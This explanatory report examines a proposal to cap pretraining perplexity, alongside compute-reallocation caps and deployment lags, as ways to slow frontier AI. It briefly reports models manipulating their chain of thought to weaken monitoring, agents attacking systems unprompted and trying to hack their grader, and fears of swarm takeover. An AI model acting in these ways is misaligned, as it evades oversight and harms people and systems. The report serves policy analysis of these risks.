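# The AI Futures Project's analysis of capping pretraining perplexity to pace AI progress

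## What perplexity measures and why it might serve as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 2 December 2026, Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, published *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They considered a simple version of the idea, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and concluded that it would be good, but less good than other proposals for slowing AI down.

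People in this debate use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, whether through an agreement, a law or a company's own choice. Every pacing scheme needs a quantity to limit, and perplexity is only one candidate. The AI Futures Project prefers computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to move compute out of capabilities R&D, the work of making models more capable, and into serving customers and safety research.

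The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project also released a policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, that July, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. Its researchers regard a slowdown as urgent, so in their analysis of perplexity they take the need for one as given and assess how well a perplexity cap would achieve it.

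### Two stages of training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a bracket. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result, called a base model, can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

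Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. Today it consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that perplexity does not depend on post-training. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the stages differently. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

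### From probabilities to perplexity

To measure a base model, a developer takes a text that was not in the training data and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity of the model on that text is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding text)

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Researchers also call L the pretraining loss or the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity proper is exp(L). In Raschka's example the text is "I really like chocolate": one gives the model the first three words, reads off the probability of "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, does the same for every other target token and averages the results.

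Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11. Their average is 0.73, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.07. A model that split its probability evenly between two tokens at every step, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of exactly 2, so one can read perplexity as the effective number of equally likely options per token. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity rises whenever the average does, so a limit on one also limits the other, and people often say "perplexity" when they mean its logarithm.

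Perplexity can also be understood as a measure of how well a model compresses text. A program that stores text can use few bits for a token to which the model assigned a high probability and many for one to which it assigned a low probability, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor, and says that progress in compression is the key to understanding progress in AI.

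OpenAI published its values for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, the company measured all of them on one fixed dataset from its own codebase. Three of the values, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists them, convert as follows if they are in natural logarithms:

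| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1.31 |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 1.10 |

The "typical" probability is the geometric mean, exp(−L). These perplexities assume that the losses use natural logarithms, which is the usual convention for cross-entropy loss and how Raschka explains OpenAI's chart. In base 2, the same three losses would give perplexities of 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69, with the models in the same order. All the numbers are low partly because the text is source code, which is more repetitive than ordinary prose.

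### Why the tokenizer matters

The perplexity formula divides by the number of tokens, and each company splits text into tokens with its own tokenizer. Perplexities of different companies' models therefore can't be compared directly.

Two models can predict a passage equally well but have different losses per token because their tokenizers split it differently. Suppose each model has a total loss of 117 nats on the same passage. (A nat is the unit of −log p when the logarithm is natural.) If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 170, the first model scores 117/130 = 0.90 per token and the second scores 117/170 = 0.69. That gap of 0.21 comes entirely from the difference in tokenizers, and it is nearly as large as the gap in the table between GPT-3.5 and the newer model.

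Within hours of OpenAI's post, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look much closer to any fixed per-token limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a related concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means fewer tokens for the same text, so an uncorrected switch would raise the later per-token figures and hide some progress.

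The employees are right that the arithmetic is easy. One divides the total by a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters or bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English or code). If the passage above is 520 bytes long, both models score 117/520 = 0.225 nats per byte, or about 0.32 bits per byte. This works only if both models are tested on the same text.

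Choosing that text is harder than dividing by its length. A model does better on text that resembles its training data, so a test made of code favors models trained on more code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the collections varied, they ruled out comparing the resulting models by loss on a fixed dataset. They used an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and accepted noisier results. At the largest compute budget they tried, which was still small, better data had multiplied the efficiency of training compute by 12.0 and better model design had multiplied it by 3.7.

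Some evidence suggests that they don't distort comparisons much in practice. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov computed tokenizer-independent log-perplexity for the base models behind 19 openly downloadable reasoning models, using three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous) newer than anything the models had trained on. The results on the three mixes correlated strongly. The correlation was sometimes weaker on single datasets, which is a reason to build a shared test from many sources. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put one together pretty easily.

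### What makes loss attractive as a yardstick

Most measures of AI ability are benchmarks, which are sets of scored questions, and they stay useful only briefly. At first no model can answer the questions, so scores sit near zero or near chance. A few years later every good model can answer them, and the scores crowd together at the top. Loss suffers less from both problems. It averages over every token of a long text, so a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 20% shows an improvement, even though it would still fail the question. Pachocki argues that benchmarks saturate while perplexity has stayed the same scale for years. The technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observing that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

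The other attraction is that developers can forecast it. Work on what the field calls scaling laws goes back to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and to a 2020 paper whose first author was the same Jared Kaplan who now answers for Anthropic. These researchers found that loss falls along a smooth power law as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the "Chinchilla" work of 2022, gave the relation a form that is still standard:

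L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (no longer the number of tokens in a test text) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit A, B, α, β and E to a set of small training runs, then use the law to predict the loss of a large one. They also use it to decide how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. The Chinchilla results suggest about 20 tokens per parameter.

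A company can use a scaling law to estimate, before a training run starts, whether the model will cross an agreed perplexity value, and it can monitor the loss during the run and stop before that happens. This makes perplexity useful as a limit, because a rule about finished models comes too late if training the model at all is dangerous.

The term E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody knows where the floor lies for OpenAI's dataset, a weakness that Pachocki concedes. This matters because the significance of a given drop in loss depends on how close the loss is to the floor. Suppose the excess over the floor shrinks as compute to the power −0.15, an exponent picked for illustration. If the floor is at 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the excess and takes about 100 times the compute. If the floor is at 0.20,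 the same fall removes only a seventh of the excess and takes less than three times the compute.

### Loss and what a model can do

A limit on loss makes sense only if lower loss brings more ability, and over wide ranges it does. The best recent evidence from a controlled setting is in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares models of several sizes and several ways of stretching a limited stock of data. Benchmark results from all the runs fell onto a single curve when plotted against loss in bits per byte, and how a model had reached a given loss made no visible difference. This evidence calls for some caution because the models were small to medium. They scored near chance on the harder benchmarks, which covered mathematics, trivia and programming, so the researchers instead measured how well each model predicted the correct answer, which is itself a kind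 of loss. The pattern was the same on five reading and reasoning benchmarks scored by ordinary accuracy.

The usual way to predict a model's benchmark accuracy is to predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, so errors in the first step feed into the second. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple instead predicted accuracy directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that −log Q = A/C^α described twelve benchmarks well, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. Fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about two percentage points. Its largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Loss still has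 an advantage for pacing, because the formula holds for only one training recipe. A company that finds a better recipe gets more ability from the same compute, and loss would reflect at least the part of that gain that comes from pretraining.

The same paper reviews an older dispute relevant to where to set a limit. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Du and colleagues (2024) linked these jumps to thresholds in loss, with an ability emerging once loss falls below a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) had argued that such jumps can be artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides smooth improvement. If the thresholds are real, a limit set just above one would keep a particular ability from appearing. If the jumps are artefacts, no loss value is a natural stopping place, and any limit is a judgement about how much general ability is too much. In either case, the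 loss can't be used to predict which ability will come next.

Pretraining loss is a less reliable guide to ability when models have similar loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that were identical except for weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. After further training on step-by-step reasoning, models with about the same pretraining loss sometimes performed differently, and in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that a wide model with 64 layers reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers on the same 250 billion tokens, yet scored slightly worse on benchmarks. These reversals are too small to hide a gap like the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but two models exactly at an agreed limit could still differ in ability, and a company can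 choose settings with this in mind.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown mathematically why reversals have to occur. Loss rewards two things at once, being right and being suitably confident. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the probability 1−γ. Its log-perplexity, in the account of Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, is then

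−a log(1−γ) − (1−a) log γ

A model that is right 80% of the time but 99% confident scores 0.93. One that is right only 70% of the time, and 70% confident, scores 0.61. The less accurate model gets a much better (lower) score because each confident mistake adds a lot to the other model's score.

Their second result is a proof that, for a common class of models, if the model can copy some endlessly long string of bits with complete confidence, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them goes to zero. This happens because such a model responds almost identically to two long inputs that differ in a single place, and one wrong token in a very long text barely changes the average. A token given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to the total, but averaged over 10,000 tokens that is less than 0.001 nats each, even though the wrong token may be the one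 that matters in real work. The proof shows that such failures exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use, and the supporting experiments used copying tasks on a toy model and on Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards.

All these studies compare loss with scores on particular benchmarks. People in this debate mostly measure general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The statistical method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Ivanov reports that the best models have gained 16.6 points a year by Epoch's method.

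Unlike a score like that, pretraining loss doesn't reflect capability gained after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. These appear to be ECI points, in which case the difference equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, and attributed it to reasoning models.

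The two measures also diverged in the opposite direction in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster than before but ECI showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation that METR researchers offered on 5 December, which is that models differ in how much use they make of additional output tokens, or room to think at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its usual reports.

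## Calls to slow down and the compute-cap proposal, September to 18 November 2026

Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower AI development more than two months before OpenAI published its perplexity figures. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and monitoring means checking whether it does.

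OpenAI's main monitoring method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this less and less because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They also mixed it with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. Better pretraining was also making models much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning. A limit on pretraining would slow that trend directly, but Pachocki proposed no such limit in September.

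He hoped instead that companies would slow down voluntarily until the industry had shared safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing. Auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. The strongest argument he saw for training smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI. OpenAI would meanwhile keep working towards automated AI research, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. On the same day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, the company announced that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But according to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers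 handed over.

About a week later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

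Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend the time on alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

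### METR's estimate and the forecast of 10 November

Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development soon got an outside check. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

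The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, either of which could explain the lower figure of 1.4.

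METR also guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Outsiders can't check this estimate well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

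Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's numbers that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The figure matches a multiplicative split that attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74, whereas taking 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8. If AI's share stays at 80%, the same arithmetic turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4, and the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models into 1.3.

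A 1.7-fold speed-up would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had until then found progress behind the scenario on most measures. The speed-up surprised the group, since less than three months earlier the chance of one that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive.

The forecasters mainly want to date the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly an AI system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They tried several methods, most of them simple extrapolations:

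| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its R&D tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gain that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
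| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it accounts for better AI speeding up AI development. When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. Everyone in the group now expects SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. The methods share inputs, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source.

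Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both companies' findings could be accurate, since they may automate research at different speeds. If so, a forecast that relies so heavily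 on one company applies more to the fastest developer than to the industry.

The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Its forecasters think that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

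### Moving compute out of capabilities R&D

People who agreed that AI progress should slow down had not settled what companies should do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained on 18 November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, so opponents could attack measures its supporters did not want and supporters could promise benefits it would not bring. A few outlines existed. IFP, a policy think tank, had proposed that companies shift resources away from automated AI research once that research crosses a risk threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had listed four options, the first being a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.

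Larsen and Dean's compute proposal, published on its own website on 17 November and on the group's blog the next day, is much more detailed. Under the proposal, each company would first disclose how it uses its compute, with verification, and then shift that compute away from capabilities R&D.

Disclosure comes first because companies could otherwise cheat on almost any limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this holds even for rules that aren't about compute. For example, a company that has promised not to use its newest model for research could break that promise on chips that auditors don't monitor, and accounting for all the chips would prevent this.

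Under the proposal, each company would begin by logging everything that runs on its GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Larsen and Dean want one database entry for each workload, listing the GPU-hours used, the type of chip, and who ran it. Depending on the workload, the entry would also record the model, the data or code, and whether the output feeds into training. Entries for research jobs would link to any agent that started the job and any agents the job started. Without those links, an auditor would struggle to follow research that AI systems launch by themselves.

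The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100, and sorts the workloads. Capabilities R&D covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The central cases are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running finished models (inference) to support any of these. AI classifiers would do part of the sorting and people would do the rest. Larsen and Dean also count idle chips separately, because spare and newly installed machines would otherwise distort the shares.

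Their example shows what a company's disclosure might look like before and after the shift:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns total just under 100% because of rounding. Before the shift, about 2% of compute goes to serving customers in ways that feed back into training, such as when the company trains on their conversations. Including this use, the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. Customers would get far more capacity, so a company would not have to leave expensive chips unused under the plan.

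Each company would publish such a disclosure perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor would verify it. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under California's AI law, SB 53, and moving later to financial disclosures, which carry real liability. They hope that a chief executive who could face penalties would check the numbers carefully before signing them.

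### What a 15% cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by AI's own research, by about a year. With less compute, a company can run fewer experiments and has to train smaller models.

A toy calculation, much cruder than a real forecast, shows why the delay could be about that long. Suppose a company's total compute triples every year and its capabilities depend only on the cumulative compute it has spent on capabilities R&D. Suppose also that it would reach a given capability level in one year if it kept spending 66% of its compute on that R&D, as in the example. Under a 15% cap starting today, it would take just under 2.1 years, a delay of 13 months. If its total compute only doubled each year, the delay would be 17 months. The delay is limited because total compute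 keeps growing, so 15% of it soon equals 66% of today's total.

This reasoning depends on compute being the main constraint on research. Pachocki wrote in his September essay that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute, which lends the premise some support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same idea to model time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In that model, better algorithms come from experiments, experiments need compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. But the model's assumptions rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project takes that possibility seriously, and a compute cap might slow progress less in that case.

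There is also evidence that experiments that use little compute can yield substantial progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation and hardware needed to develop each one. Among the innovations that used significant resources, requirements doubled each year. He nevertheless doubts that compute caps alone would slow innovation much. His estimates are for individual innovations, whereas Larsen and Dean would limit a company's total compute. A company under their cap could still run any one of those experiments, but it could run fewer at once and would have to choose them more carefully. Skilled researchers, human or AI, would recover part of the loss by choosing well.

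The line between capabilities work and other work is probably the proposal's weakest point. A better way of checking a model's answers, for example, may improve safety but may also serve as a training signal. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition can track exactly which activities improve capabilities. They would settle for one that slows progress when companies cut the compute it covers, still works when companies relabel their work, and lets reasonable experts agree on cases. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these criteria, but it would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. So they make exceptions, and in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt useful capabilities work. If auditors found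 the exceptions too hard to judge, they would consider dropping those for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

A company could also cheat by running experiments on computers outside the audited fleet or mislabeling projects, and its staff could hide work from its leaders. Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown against such cheating, but estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

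Another doubt concerns where compute for safety research should come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a regulator that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. In the model's baseline, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would instead send customers more compute. However, Gan's regulator must meet a deadline for every new capability and keep customers' losses under a ceiling. Those constraints restrict the long delay the AI Futures Project wants, so the result is only weak evidence against its plan.

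Larsen and Dean say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as the group's own Plan A. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Deployment lags

A compute cap limits how much capabilities research a company can do, while a deployment lag limits which AI models may help with it. Lifland and Dean (2026), who post on the forum LessWrong as elifland and romeo, define deployment lags in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a three-month lag, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model is at least three months old or is no more capable than those the company had already trained three months earlier. They also describe a freeze, which bars every model above a chosen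 capability level from AI research while it lasts. Either rule can cover only use inside the company or use by customers as well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but lists speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. To slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next, he suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

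Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how fast AI could take off. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each day of waiting therefore added at least two days of delay, but both delays were well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean estimated a much longer delay, of a year, from a 15% cap, but they made that estimate separately, and a longer wait would also add more delay.

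Lifland and Dean judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or freezes, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research at once, while a lag or freeze has more lasting, structural benefits. Either approach leaves an overhang, a stock of unused progress that companies could exploit once the limit ended. Setting politics aside, Lifland and Dean would combine the two, but if one turned out to be much more feasible, they would push for that one.

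## OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposal, 22 November 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published five days after Larsen and Dean's compute proposal, Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's base models for the first time and asked other developers to agree on limits based partly on that measure. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify releasing them. That passage links to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so the post was partly a response to Anthropic's call.

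### The published values

Pachocki matched several of the published values with abilities that he thinks came with them. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists them:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Efficient chain-of-thought reasoning, which led to OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models |
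| below 0.8 | Later models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Not named | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | None announced | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics" at about 0.76. OpenAI staff watched in their internal chat as it answered questions that researchers had thought about for years. Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) points out that the company did not say which model it was.

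These differences look small because loss is a logarithm averaged over tokens. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would make a compressed file only 9% smaller. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, however, the difference adds up to 70 nats, so the better model assigns the whole program a probability more than 10^30 times higher.

Pachocki made these matches after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk and whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki does not claim to know which capabilities will come next.

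### A flat stretch, then a steep fall

The graph covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes an unreleased internal model. It plots each model's loss by release or evaluation date. Raschka would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model released between the two, whose loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Sustained improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large, and the internal model's loss is lower still.

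Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the points, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the slower rate, loss falls by less than 0.07 over three years, which is smaller than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People disagree about what caused the change in rate. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that two years of delayed pretraining work produced results at the same time.

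The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's view that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. During those years OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, which could do far more than GPT-4 despite having almost the same pretraining loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

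Pachocki's explanation, in 杨's summary, is that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring out abilities already latent in the base model. On this account, GPT-4 compressed text well enough to reason efficiently in writing, and OpenAI spent the next few years making use of that. This may be right, but it is hard to test, because one can describe almost any ability that appears in post-training as latent in the base model. For someone designing a limit, the delay matters more than which stage of training produced the abilities, because if one base model can yield several years of new abilities, capping the next base model will not stop those abilities from appearing.

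### Why Pachocki wants a limit

Pachocki argues that perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence no matter how much of the development process AI has automated. Compute is a less suitable measure because it does not reflect better training methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made the same point in a personal comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seemed to explain a large part of the recent acceleration.

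Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress to the window between 0.68 and 0.70, where he expects further transformative capabilities. He does not know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them today. If the figures use natural logarithms, as assumed earlier, a model in that window would have a perplexity of about 2, meaning it would typically give the correct token in OpenAI's code a probability of about one half.

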